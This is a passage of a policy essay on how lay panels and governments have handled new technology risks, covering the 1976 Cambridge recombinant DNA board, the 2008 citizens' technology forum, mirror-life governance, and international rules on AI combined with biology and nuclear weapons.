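In 1976 Harvard University planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The plan caused a public argument, and a local weekly newspaper published an exposé. The city council held two hearings that summer in front of overflow audiences, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records that Mayor Alfred Vellucci told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room did not know what the scientists' abbreviations meant. On 7 July the council voted five to four for a three-month "good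 faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments. It also decided to set up a review board.

James Sullivan, the city manager, chose the members and explained his reasoning in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He invited residents from different parts of the city and different walks of life. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of biologists because scientists were divided about the hazards, and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds.

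Sullivan's letter lists eight people, including the city's health commissioner, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital, a nurse and a businessman who had been mayor. Cambridge Day, a local news outlet, puts the number at seven and says none had experience in biological research. One, however, was a doctor certified in infectious diseases, a specialty missing from the 2019 meeting on mirror bacteria.

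Sullivan asked the board whether experiments at "P3", the second-strictest of four levels of physical containment, might harm public health in the city. Members could hire consultants with his approval, ask for laboratory plans and request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. The board met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury, hearing both sides. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, it listened to 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25.

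The board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under slightly stricter rules than the federal NIH guidelines. On 7 February 1977 the council passed City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. It contained several safeguards beyond the federal rules:

- Each institution's safety committee had to include a technician and at least one community representative from outside the institution.
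- P3 experiments had to use specially weakened organisms as well as a sealed laboratory.
- Institutions had to try to check whether the organisms were surviving in their workers' bodies, and to report unusual illnesses to the city.
- A new city committee would review proposals and visit laboratories.
- If the NIH relaxed its containment rules for an experiment, the city committee still had to approve the change.
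- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory.

The ordinance also banned experiments that the NIH considered more hazardous than these. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that even Vellucci, who had wanted to ban recombinant DNA research from the city altogether, voted for the ordinance. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both told The Harvard Crimson that the citizens' panel had impressed them. A panel that wins the respect of both sides has probably given each a fair hearing, though this does not prove that its conclusion was correct. Cambridge Day suggests that the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument, which is an advantage before any lay panel.

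In 1981 the Cambridge council extended its recombinant DNA rules to private companies by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. A 1993 version of the rules, in the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022), still requires laboratories to follow the NIH guidelines and the city's own health regulations.

Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strict ordinance unexpectedly made the city friendly to business. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, the historian Robin Scheffler explains that settled rules gave lenders and property developers some of the evidence they wanted that a long-term investment in laboratories made sense. But Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, which would have attracted companies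 anyway. By contrast, a speaker at a 2025 workshop on mirror life recalled that two early Californian companies, Genentech and Cetus, had built their first plants in towns with less strict rules than San Francisco and Berkeley. The Cambridge case shows that strict local rules need not drive an industry away, but it is weak evidence that they attract one.

The board had two advantages that panels on combined risks usually lack. The people who would decide had asked for its advice, and they had legal power over the laboratories. A city council cannot do much about an AI model that people can download anywhere, or a pathogen released in another country. Sullivan had asked the board only about public health in Cambridge, so its members, like the scientists at Asilomar, had no mandate to decide whether anyone should use the technique to alter human beings.

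### The 2008 forum on converging technologies

In March 2008, researchers at Arizona State University and North Carolina State University ran the National Citizens' Technology Forum, which asked lay people about NBIC convergence and the prospect of using it to enhance human abilities. In *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008) give the number of participants as 74, in panels at six universities from New Hampshire to California. Other figures also circulate because people dropped out. The organisers selected 89 of more than 350 applicants, 85 of them came to the first meeting, and at most 73 answered the same questions before and after the forum.

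The organisers adapted the Danish consensus conference to a much larger country. Participants read a 61-page briefing checked by outside experts, then met in their panels for a weekend. Over the next few weeks, members of all six panels joined nine two-hour online discussions, some with specialists. Each panel then met for a second weekend and wrote its own report. Participants who finished received $500 each, which would have totalled $37,000 for 74 people, excluding staff, travel and rooms.

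All six panels doubted that regulating these technologies would be effective and wanted the public to receive more information. Five wanted research on treating disease to come before research on enhancement, and five wanted fair access to whatever scientists developed. Three worried that the technologies might reach terrorists or have unexpected military uses.

Catastrophe was a minor theme, partly because of how the organisers set up the discussion. The background material included fictional scenes about printed organs, a brain chip that delivers information overnight and a system that tracks people by the DNA in sewage. The five specialists who answered questions covered law and ethics, brain implants, medical regulation, nanotechnology and philosophy. None was there as an expert on weapons or security, so participants could raise such dangers but had nobody to tell them which were realistic.

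Forum participants' average support for government spending on enhancement research fell from 7.3 to 6.3 on an 11-point scale. A sceptic might have expected the forum to produce enthusiasm, because the National Science Foundation funded the centre that ran it and had also convened the 2001 workshop that promoted NBIC convergence.

### What 74 people can show

In the most often quoted survey result, 82% of participants were at least somewhat certain before the forum that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks, and 66% were afterwards. That is a net drop of about 12 people out of 73.

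The 73 participants had volunteered in response to advertisements and were not representative of the country. Only 9% were Republicans, compared with 27% of Americans, and 31% had been to graduate school, compared with 9%. Even with a random sample of 73, the 66% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. People in the same panel also influenced one another, so in some ways the forum provides six observations rather than 73. It is fair to conclude that these participants became less certain, but the forum can't show what the whole country would think after a similar month.

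The answers to the other survey questions make the results harder to interpret. The table shows results from Hamlett and colleagues and from Michael Cobb's later analysis. For some questions, 85 people answered before the forum and only 68 afterwards.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks | 23% | 46% |
| Thought the risks would exceed the benefits | 6% | 28% |
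| Had no opinion on risks and benefits | 55% | 3% |
| Worried about the technologies | 65% | 80% |
| Hopeful about the technologies | 98% | 98% |
| Opposed implants that send information from one brain to another | 30% | 51% |
| Supported implants that detect disease early | 89% | 89% |
| Average number of correct answers to six factual questions | 4.0 | 5.3 |

The forum's organisers asked about benefits and risks in more than one way, and the results differed as a result. The share of optimists fell from 82% to 66% on one version of the question but doubled from 23% to 46% on another, which let people answer that they had no opinion. Among those who did give an opinion on that second version, the share who expected the benefits to be greater barely moved, from about 51% to 47%. The main effect of the forum was that people who had no view formed one, and they divided between optimism and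 concern.

Michael Cobb also tested whether people in groups give in to the majority. On risks and benefits, only one of the six panels moved further in the direction it already leaned, and that change could easily have been due to chance. He warns that the result might not hold for a subject people already feel strongly about. Enhancement was new to most participants, whereas many people now have firm opinions about AI.

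He found no link between how much people knew and how their opinions changed. This may be because the factual questions were about definitions, which have little bearing on whether someone wants a brain chip. The study also had no comparison group that read the briefing without meeting, so reading alone might have produced much of the change at a fraction of the cost. He thinks researchers should test cheaper methods against full deliberation.

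### What the participants thought of the forum

*Beyond Engagement Exercises* (Powell, Delborne and Colin, 2011) reports that most participants enjoyed the forum and felt that nobody had dominated it. But most were highly critical of the online sessions, which they found chaotic, and complained that some of their main questions had gone unanswered. In the organisers' survey, the share who preferred to deliberate face to face rose from 33% to 70%, while the share who preferred to deliberate online fell from 18% to 3%.

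Powell and colleagues report that most participants saw the forum as a research project and therefore expected it to have little political effect. This fits the survey, in which participants felt better able to discuss policy afterwards but slightly less confident that their views could influence it.

The American participants had good reason to doubt their influence. In Denmark, the Board of Technology takes a panel's recommendations to parliament. The American organisers promised only to circulate the reports as widely as they could, and a year later some of the researchers briefed a group in Congress that followed nanotechnology. No official had asked for the reports or was required to respond to them. The Cambridge board had fewer members and no national reach, but it changed the law within two months of finishing its work.

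### The 2025 workshop on mirror life

Arizona State University returned to public engagement on 3 October 2025, when it held a workshop on mirror life in Washington with the University of Nevada, Reno. Biosafety officers, scientists, ethicists, policy analysts and congressional staff discussed how to involve the public, but the workshop was not itself a public deliberation. The agenda, CSPO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Considerations for Mirror Life* (2025), allots half an hour of the day-long programme to public engagement.

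When the organisers polled participants at the start, 36% did not know how risky it would be to create mirror life, 27% said moderately risky, and 34% said very or extremely risky. Only 27% wanted to ban research to create mirror organisms at this stage, while 31% opposed a ban and 42% were unsure. But 80% thought governments should already be considering regulation.

The organisers' commentary, published by the University of Kent, reports a consensus that efforts to create self-replicating mirror organisms should not proceed. This is hard to reconcile with the 27% who supported a prohibition that morning. Some participants may have changed their minds during the day or opposed the research without wanting a formal ban. The agenda included two more polls, but the commentary gives no closing figures that would resolve the discrepancy.

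The organisers and participants made several proposals for involving the public:

- Begin before scientists can build a mirror organism, and return to the public as the evidence changes.
- Ask people about their values and let them help to shape the policy options.
- Use quick methods that take weeks, so that the results arrive in time to be useful.
- Combine local decisions, as in Cambridge, with international rules, so that research does not simply move to places with weaker oversight.

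One of the organisers said that people in the policy community often fear engaging the public too early, because they doubt that lay people can understand new science. A participant complained that someone had already made a film about mirror life as the "modern zombies". If the policy community waits, many people may first hear about the subject from a film like that.

### What dialogues on other technologies have found

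The workshop's speaker on public engagement had spent about 15 years running dialogues on subjects such as nuclear waste, gene editing and cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Participants read background material written at a level suitable for a 14- or 15-year-old, watch a short video before each session and compare policy options. At the end, they may have to divide an imaginary budget.

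In a project on human gene editing, organisers first asked participants to draw the healthcare system, and one drew a game of musical chairs. In later discussions, participants cared most about who would make the choice, whether they could afford the treatment and how it would affect their own well-being. They did not distinguish between editing a patient's cells and making changes that children inherit, although this distinction matters greatly to experts.

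This is a problem for Evans and colleagues, who treat that line as a model barrier because it marks a difference people care about. The line may still be a sensible place to stop, since a mistake that children inherit is harder to contain. But scientists should ask the public before claiming that a barrier reflects public values. The same applies to the proposal to stop before making a mirror ribosome, which few lay people would recognise as a moral boundary unless someone explained what it leads to.

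The speaker said that participants discussing how to cool the planet supported limited field experiments that scientists could stop and reverse, but did not yet support releasing chemicals that scientists could not control. Participants distinguished research from full use. A panel on AI and biology might make similar distinctions, for example between testing a model in a closed laboratory and releasing it to everyone.

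The dialogue closest to the subject of catastrophic risk was about asteroids and was held for NASA, the US space agency. Participants disliked the official name, the Asteroid Initiative, and preferred "planetary defense". They also asked who was in charge of protecting the Earth, which NASA did not consider its job. The speaker believes their answers helped lead to the agency's planetary defence office. The case suggests that lay people can discuss an unlikely disaster sensibly and notice a gap in responsibility that officials have overlooked.

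An online participant at the workshop objected that, in exercises they had seen, the public's reaction depended entirely on how the organisers described the technology, and another accurate description would probably have produced a different answer. The speaker agreed that wording matters and cited the asteroid dialogue as a good example. But that example supports the objection, since one label put people off and another won them over.

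A former US official in the audience expected that somebody would eventually try to build mirror life, and wanted to ask how to prepare for that rather than whether scientists should build it. This change would probably shift participants' discussion from bans and research funding to medicines and monitoring.

None of these exercises asked lay people about a catastrophe caused by technologies acting together. The Cambridge board considered one technology, the 2008 forum considered a combination but concentrated on human enhancement, and the discussion of asteroids concerned a natural danger. The exercises still provide useful evidence about how to run such a discussion.

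### Choices for an organiser

Recruitment affects how far the result can be generalised. Advertisements attract people who are already interested, as they did in 2008. A better method is to send invitations to random addresses, then choose among those who accept so that the group matches the population in age, education and politics. For AI, the organisers should also match the share of people who distrust the technology. Paying participants helps people who would lose wages or have to pay for childcare if they attended.

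A catastrophic risk crosses borders, so a panel from one country leaves out most of the people in danger. The workshop's speaker described a one-day event before the 2015 Paris climate conference that involved 10,000 people at 97 sites in 76 countries. He said the organisers kept the cost down by translating the same material for every site. An event on that scale lets organisers compare opinions between countries, but participants have little time to question experts in a single day.

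The right size for a group depends on its purpose. A dozen people can question witnesses closely and write a report, as the Cambridge board did, but measuring opinion takes many more. For example, organisers could test whether the wording of the briefing matters by giving two groups different but equally accurate versions. If one version left 82% of people optimistic and the other 66%, the organisers would need roughly 115 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if people in the same small group influenced one another. The test would answer much of the objection about wording, because readers could see which conclusions both groups reached.

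The briefing should explain where experts disagree. On AI, for example, it could give the estimates and reasons of both sides in the 2023 collaboration. It should leave out dangerous methods, because lay people can weigh a trade-off without them.

Organisers should let the panel call some of its own witnesses. The witnesses should be as varied as the members of a good expert panel, and should include sceptics. Sullivan's design for the Cambridge board, in which supporters and opponents give evidence and people with less at stake reach the conclusion, works well here. The panel also needs time for a second round of questions, since members often discover from the first answers what they have not understood.

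As with a scientists' conference, the organiser should find a body to receive the recommendations before sending invitations. That body should promise to reply in writing by a fixed date, accepting each recommendation or giving reasons for rejecting it. If nobody will agree to reply, the organiser should tell participants from the start that they are taking part in research.

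## Turning conclusions into policy

The Cambridge board of 1976 changed local law because a city council had asked for its advice and could act on it. Most deliberations about combined risks are not requested by a body with that power, so somebody has to take their conclusions to those with money or authority, such as funders, advisory bodies, national governments, treaty members or companies. These differ in whom they can bind.

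### What each route can bind

A funder can act quickly because it can stop paying for a line of research without a vote. Scientists who depend on its grants have to comply, but anyone with other funding can ignore it. An advisory brief is not binding, even on the official who requested it, but it can put an unfamiliar subject on an agenda and give a cautious minister something to cite.

National law applies to everyone in a country, whoever pays them, and the government can enforce it with fines or prison, but it is slow to pass and usually doesn't apply abroad. A treaty can cover many countries, but it binds only those that join, and most of them then need their own laws to control their laboratories and companies. A company can change its product within days and specify the change in more technical detail than a legislator could, but it can usually reverse the change just as easily.

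With a combined risk, it also matters whether a rule covers both technologies. A ban on making a dangerous virus may leave a scientist free to design one with AI, and a rule about AI models may not affect the company that prints the DNA.

### Who refuses to pay for mirror life

Funders were among the first to act on the 2024 warning about mirror life. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several American funders have said they will not support research aimed at creating it, or that the synthetic biology they fund should avoid enabling it. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, took the milder step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research with "potential misuse risk".

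The firmest decision came on 20 July 2026. In its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, and a footnote places the creation of mirror organisms in that category. How far the policy restrains a scientist depends on who is paying:

- Federal money cannot pay for making a mirror organism. Scientists who find that a federally funded project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they and their institution can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.
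- A university that receives federal money but uses a private donation for such work has to report it to its main federal funder every year. The government strongly encourages the university to prevent the work but does not forbid it.
- The government encourages institutions with no federal money to follow equivalent procedures, and warns that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for grants and contracts later.

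According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States, including privately funded work, would require a new statute. Someone who paid a private laboratory to try to create a mirror bacterium would therefore not violate the policy.

The footnote also leaves the dispute about mirror ribosomes to reviewers. It mentions organisms but not the steps towards them, so a chemist who wants a mirror ribosome to make drugs could honestly say that the project would create no organism. Researchers declare in writing whether the policy covers their proposal, and the funding agency checks the declaration. If the policy might apply, a single government-wide body reviews the project, normally within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers said the policy did not apply.

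Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. NIH said in a notice dated 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that it was working with the rest of the government to put the policy into effect. An earlier suspension of potentially dangerous federally funded research remains in force until the guidance and the review system are ready.

### Advice to governments on mirror life

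Britain's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, chaired a roundtable on mirror life in January 2025. The British government states in its notes of the meeting (2025) that they are not government policy. Participants discussed the need to separate research on mirror components, such as single enzymes, from work on anything that can copy itself. Regulators need this distinction to avoid stifling useful research, according to the notes. The American footnote contains much the same distinction.

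In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the World Health Organization (WHO) considers catastrophic harm plausible and shares the 38 scientists' doubt that anyone could deploy treatments widely enough. It recommends that governments wanting to act use its existing non-binding framework on the responsible use of the life sciences, which offers ways to review projects, oversee funding and handle publication.

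UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, a body of independent experts, has called for a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. In an earlier concept note for the committee's report on synthetic biology, UNESCO warned that the text did not necessarily represent the views of its member states. Attributing the call for a moratorium to UNESCO as a whole would therefore suggest more agreement among governments than exists.

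The committee's advice has occasionally gained more official status. In 1993 it began drafting a declaration on the human genome, which UNESCO's member states adopted in 1997. Even that declaration was a statement of principle and was not legally binding. A similar statement on mirror life might still help a national funder that wanted to cite an international standard when refusing a grant.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board published its brief on mirror life on 9 March 2026 (UN Scientific Advisory Board, *Publications*). According to UN University's summary, the board considers the risks from mirror molecules low and those from self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". It wants a dedicated global forum where countries would define red lines and strengthen safety and monitoring.

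The board advises the Secretary-General and the UN's senior managers, according to its terms of reference (United Nations, 2025). These officials can raise the idea of a forum with governments, but governments would have to agree to take part and probably to pay for it. António Guterres, the Secretary-General who set up the board, leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will decide how hard to press for the forum.

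### The Carnegie group, RAND's strategy and the Singapore conference

The policy working group at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has the task of turning the scientific warning into detailed recommendations. Carnegie's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* names four co-chairs: Peggy Hamburg, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration; Wilmot James, a former South African member of parliament; Maria Leptin, president of the European Research Council; and Chenli Liu, who runs an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shenzhen.

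All four serve as individuals. Leptin's council could refuse to fund mirror life, but her signature on a report would not commit it to that. Liu's position may make Chinese scientists more willing to read the recommendations, though it does not amount to Chinese consent. Their willingness matters because the Chinese government heard the original warning only indirectly. The group plans to say where and how governments, scientific institutions and international bodies could set limits.

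Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, propose a more demanding programme for one government, the United States. They want it to work first with the major scientific powers, especially China, on open research, shared risk assessments and early norms. They also want it to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. Because laws and treaties take years, they recommend that American officials start on them at the same time as the diplomacy.

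The United States would give up little by promising unilaterally not to build mirror bacteria. The logic of nuclear deterrence does not apply, because a second mirror bacterium would not protect anyone from the first. Convincing other countries is harder, since research on treatments for mirror infections could look from outside like preparation for an attack. Kalra and colleagues therefore want work on countermeasures kept within limits.

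American policy makes part of their plan difficult. The July policy allows international collaboration but prohibits federal funding for life-sciences research conducted in a "country of concern", and the executive order behind it gives China as an example. American and Chinese scientists could still compare their estimates at a conference, but a federal grant could not pay for experiments in a Chinese laboratory to test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, even though both countries might trust a joint result more than one the other produced alone.

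The National University of Singapore co-hosted a conference on mirror life on 28 and 29 September 2026. The co-hosts called in The Straits Times for scrutiny to increase in stages as research comes closer to a self-replicating organism. They also suggested that Singapore's research funders could act without waiting for an international agreement.

Kalra and colleagues have less faith in responding by stages, because they expect few reliable warning signs and think it might be too late for containment once the first experiment succeeds. According to RAND's page on the strategy, the knowledge needed to reproduce and modify the organism could also spread quickly. This argument is strongest for secret work, because scientists who publish each step give warnings that funders can watch for. Increasing scrutiny by stages is therefore a reasonable way to govern open research, as long as nobody relies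 on it to catch a hidden programme.

By late 2026, the main binding measure on mirror life was the US funding ban. The co-hosts of the Singapore conference point out that no global prohibition exists and that many funding-based restrictions do not apply to privately funded research.

The Biological Weapons Convention already covers part of the danger. It prohibits biological agents, "whatever their origin or method of production", if their types or quantities have no peaceful justification. Making a mirror bacterium as a weapon would almost certainly violate the treaty, but making one to study the origin of life probably would not. Most scientists who once wanted to make mirror bacteria had peaceful reasons.

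### Rules and advice on AI combined with biology

The American policy applies when a scientist proposes to build a biological agent that a computer has designed. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even if it produces designs for new agents, unless a foreign institution or person of concern is involved. The White House science office will convene a group from several agencies to monitor developments that involve both AI and biology.

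There are good reasons for the exemption, since a design on a computer can't infect anyone and a broad ban on computational biology would stop much work on vaccines and medicines. But a design is easy to copy, and someone outside the reach of American rules could try to build it. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, points out that scientists have recently used AI to produce new viruses, and argues for several layers of defence before such abilities become more advanced. So far, the policy provides for monitoring this combination of AI and biology but doesn't limit it.

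Some AI laws cover risks from combined technologies. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code published in 2025 to help them comply lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among those risks. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. It counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Both laws place duties on AI developers and leave the screening of synthetic DNA orders to others.

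International advice on AI covers combined technologies less consistently. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, summarises the evidence on general-purpose AI. It discusses biological and chemical weapons at some length, so a health ministry could use it to understand how AI changes the existing danger from these weapons. AI in nuclear command is not one of its main subjects, and it makes no policy recommendations.

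The UN has set up a separate scientific panel of 40 experts on AI. Guterres told the members at their first meeting that AI would shape peace and security for decades, according to Global Issues' *The world is looking to you for clarity*. But the General Assembly resolution that created the panel in 2025 limits it to non-military matters. The same limit applies to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments are to discuss the panel's findings. The panel could examine how a criminal might use AI to make a pathogen, but it could not easily examine a state weapons programme, and nuclear command is outside its mandate.

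Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main global treaty on protecting nature, have considered studying the convergence of AI with synthetic biology. Their scientific advisers met in Nairobi in the summer of 2026 and prepared a draft decision, *Synthetic biology* (2026). One paragraph would create an expert group that could study this convergence, among other subjects. An alternative paragraph would declare a new group unnecessary. Both paragraphs are in square brackets, which UN negotiators use to mark text they have not agreed on.

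The treaty's members had already set up expert groups on synthetic biology in 2014, 2019 and 2024. Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026) explains why they still disagree. Engineered organisms might restore damaged ecosystems but might also spread and cause harm. A few rich countries and companies hold most of the advanced research and patents, so poorer countries fear facing the risks without sharing the benefits. Delegates who share that fear may care more about training and access to technology than about another expert group.

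Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* reports that the full conference adopted a decision on synthetic biology in Yerevan in October. Any expert group under this treaty would focus on harm to nature. It might notice that AI was speeding up the release of engineered microbes, but it would be poorly suited to discussing terrorists' use of chatbots.

The ban in the Biological Weapons Convention applies whatever the method of production, so the convention's members would not need to amend it to cover a pathogen designed with AI. But they do need advice on when a new AI model or laboratory technique has changed what an attacker could do. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes discussions that the UN's disarmament research institute convened on how to supply this advice. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working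 to Keep Up* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) calls keeping pace with science a "defining test" for the convention.

More specialists now want members of the Biological Weapons Convention to address AI. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must cover risks enabled by AI, as well as threats to agriculture and equipment. When her article appeared in late November 2026, more than fifty years after the convention took effect, members were still debating how to strengthen it.

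### Statements on AI and nuclear weapons

Governments have been more willing to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together, but they have promised little. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision itself.

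The 2022 wording also covers the work that informs the decision, so the three Western governments have promised to keep people involved when, for example, an officer relies on software to tell a real missile from a false alarm. The 2024 statement covers only the final choice, but it is valuable as the first such commitment China and the United States have made together. Neither promise is a treaty, and inspectors could not verify either without access to some of a government's most secret systems.

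The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in late 2025 on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution is a recommendation, and several of the nuclear-armed states, whose practices most needed to change, voted against it.

Diplomats have made more formal progress on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva in November 2026 to spend two years developing an international instrument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude a binding instrument by the end of that year. A group of government experts will now draft the text and recommend whether it should be binding.

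Autonomous weapons also combine AI with another technology, but Maas and his co-authors thought they were much less likely to cause a global catastrophe than AI combined with nuclear weapons. Governments have assigned experts and a two-year timetable to autonomous weapons, but have only issued statements about AI and nuclear weapons. One likely reason is that autonomous weapons are already used on battlefields, where their victims can be seen and counted.

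Two agreements from September 2026 deal with AI more generally. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, Axios reported. The incident channel could also reduce nuclear risk. If a malfunctioning AI system damaged a military network, one side could use the channel to explain quickly that it had not attacked.

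Trump also signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor could examine whether a company's safeguards stop a model from helping with a biological weapon, but the reported terms set no standard for those safeguards. Because the accord is voluntary, an auditor's unfavourable conclusion would embarrass a company but carry no legal penalty.

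### Which bodies cover combinations

| Body or agreement | Mandate | Technologies | Treatment of combinations | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US policy of July 2026 | Set conditions on federal research money | Biology, including mirror organisms | Monitors AI with biology but exempts most purely computational work | Binds recipients of federal money |
| EU AI Act | Regulate AI in the EU market | AI | Accompanying code lists biological and nuclear weapons | Binding on developers; the code is voluntary |
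| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Advise the Secretary-General and senior managers | Any | Separate briefs on AI, synthetic biology and mirror life | None |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Give ethical advice | Life sciences | Moratorium call concerns mirror life | None |
| WHO | Guide governments on health | Life sciences | Questions and answers on mirror life do not mention AI | None for this guidance |
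| Carnegie working group | Recommend ways to prevent mirror life | Mirror biology | Stated task concerns mirror biology | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise evidence | General-purpose AI | Covers AI with biological and chemical weapons | None |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Assess and discuss AI outside military use | AI | Could cover civilian misuse of biology; excludes nuclear command | None |
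| Biological Weapons Convention | Ban biological weapons | Biology | Ban covers agents designed with AI | Binding on members, without an inspectorate |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | Protect nature | Synthetic biology, among others | Members disputed a proposed group on AI and synthetic biology | Treaty is binding; expert advice is not |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Restrict particular weapons | Autonomous weapons, among others | Covers AI with conventional weapons | Nothing binding yet on autonomous weapons |
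| US–China statement of 2024 | Affirm human control | AI and nuclear weapons | Covers the decision to use the weapons | Political promise |
| US–China AI dialogue | Exchange views and discuss incidents | AI | Announced as a dialogue on AI in general | None announced |
| White House accord | Improve companies' internal controls | AI | Reported terms set no biological or nuclear standard | Voluntary |

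### Why conclusions stall

A combined risk can fall between the mandates of international bodies even when each does its job well. Suppose an AI model helps someone design a virus that infects cattle, a company prints the DNA, and the virus later spreads to people. WHO would deal with the human outbreak, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention could meet if they suspected an attack. The UN's AI panel might mention the model in its next assessment. None of them regulates the company that printed the DNA, although a check there might have prevented the outbreak.

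As a modest remedy, the draft decision on synthetic biology from Nairobi would have the treaty's secretariat map what other organisations are doing and look for gaps and duplication. It names eight of these organisations, from WHO to an association of companies that make synthetic genes. Governments would receive the map at their nineteenth conference, which might not take place until about 2030, since they meet roughly every two years and will hold the eighteenth in 2028.

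A single new body for all combined risks would not necessarily do better. Governments accept the existing bodies partly because each has a narrow job, and a body responsible for everything from nuclear warning systems to mirror bacteria would have little expertise in any one subject. Two existing bodies could more easily write a joint brief on one interaction between technologies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board could write one alone, since it published briefs on mirror life and AI deception ten days apart in March 2026 and its terms let it advise on subjects the UN system does not yet address.

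Consensus rules are another obstacle because they let any member block a decision. If each of a treaty's 190 members had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, it would pass only about 15% of the time (0.99¹⁹⁰). In practice, governments consult one another and object in groups, so routine proposals pass more often than this and contested ones can pass much less often.

In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, most countries wanted a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations refused a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference worked around their objection by agreeing to "develop" one. Campaigners called the mandate watered down. It keeps the United States and Russia in the talks, but it also postpones the main decision by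 two years, after more than ten years of discussion.

Countries can avoid a veto by voting. The month before the Geneva conference, 163 states in a General Assembly committee supported a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. A majority like that could write its own treaty elsewhere, as governments did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel landmines. Most countries joined that ban, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The ban still prevents injuries wherever members stop laying mines. A treaty on self-replicating organisms would protect its members much less, because an organism released by a country outside the treaty could still reach them.

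Rivalry between governments makes it harder to agree even on procedures. In October 2026 Russia, China and 16 other countries asked Secretary-General António Guterres to review the UN's mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical and biological weapons, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The mechanism's core principles date from 1990, so a review may have technical merit. But a government that might face an investigation has an interest in the rules, and its opponents may resist even a useful change because they distrust its motive. A convener who wants both sides to accept a technical proposal should therefore find sponsors from both before publishing it.

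Some conclusions stall because nobody has to respond to them. An advisory board's brief, for example, can remain on a website indefinitely without any official accepting or rejecting it. The American policy is better designed than most in this respect, because its review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, so outsiders can see whether it ever stops anything. The autonomous-weapons group has two years to produce a text.

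In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported building SpudCell, a synthetic cell assembled from non-living components that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. SpudCell is not mirror life, but progress of this kind is a reason to review the rules on mirror components. The UN board, WHO and the Carnegie group could each reconsider their advice in response, but none of them is required to.

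## Judging whether the debate is adequate

People who call the debate about combined risks inadequate do so for different reasons. Some think too few researchers study these risks, some think the wrong people do, and some think governments ignore the findings. Others think the subject already gets too much attention. Tests that an outsider can apply using public records make it easier to compare these views.

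### Six tests and what to look for

An adequate debate should do reasonably well on six tests, each with a sign that an outsider can check:

1. Coverage of interactions: somebody has published an estimate or an experiment that compares the danger with and without the second technology.
2. The right disciplines: for each step in the argument, the participants include a specialist who would notice if it were wrong.
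3. Representation of those at risk: people from the places that would suffer helped to set the question or voted on the recommendations.
4. Timing: serious discussion and the first precautions came before anyone could do the dangerous thing.
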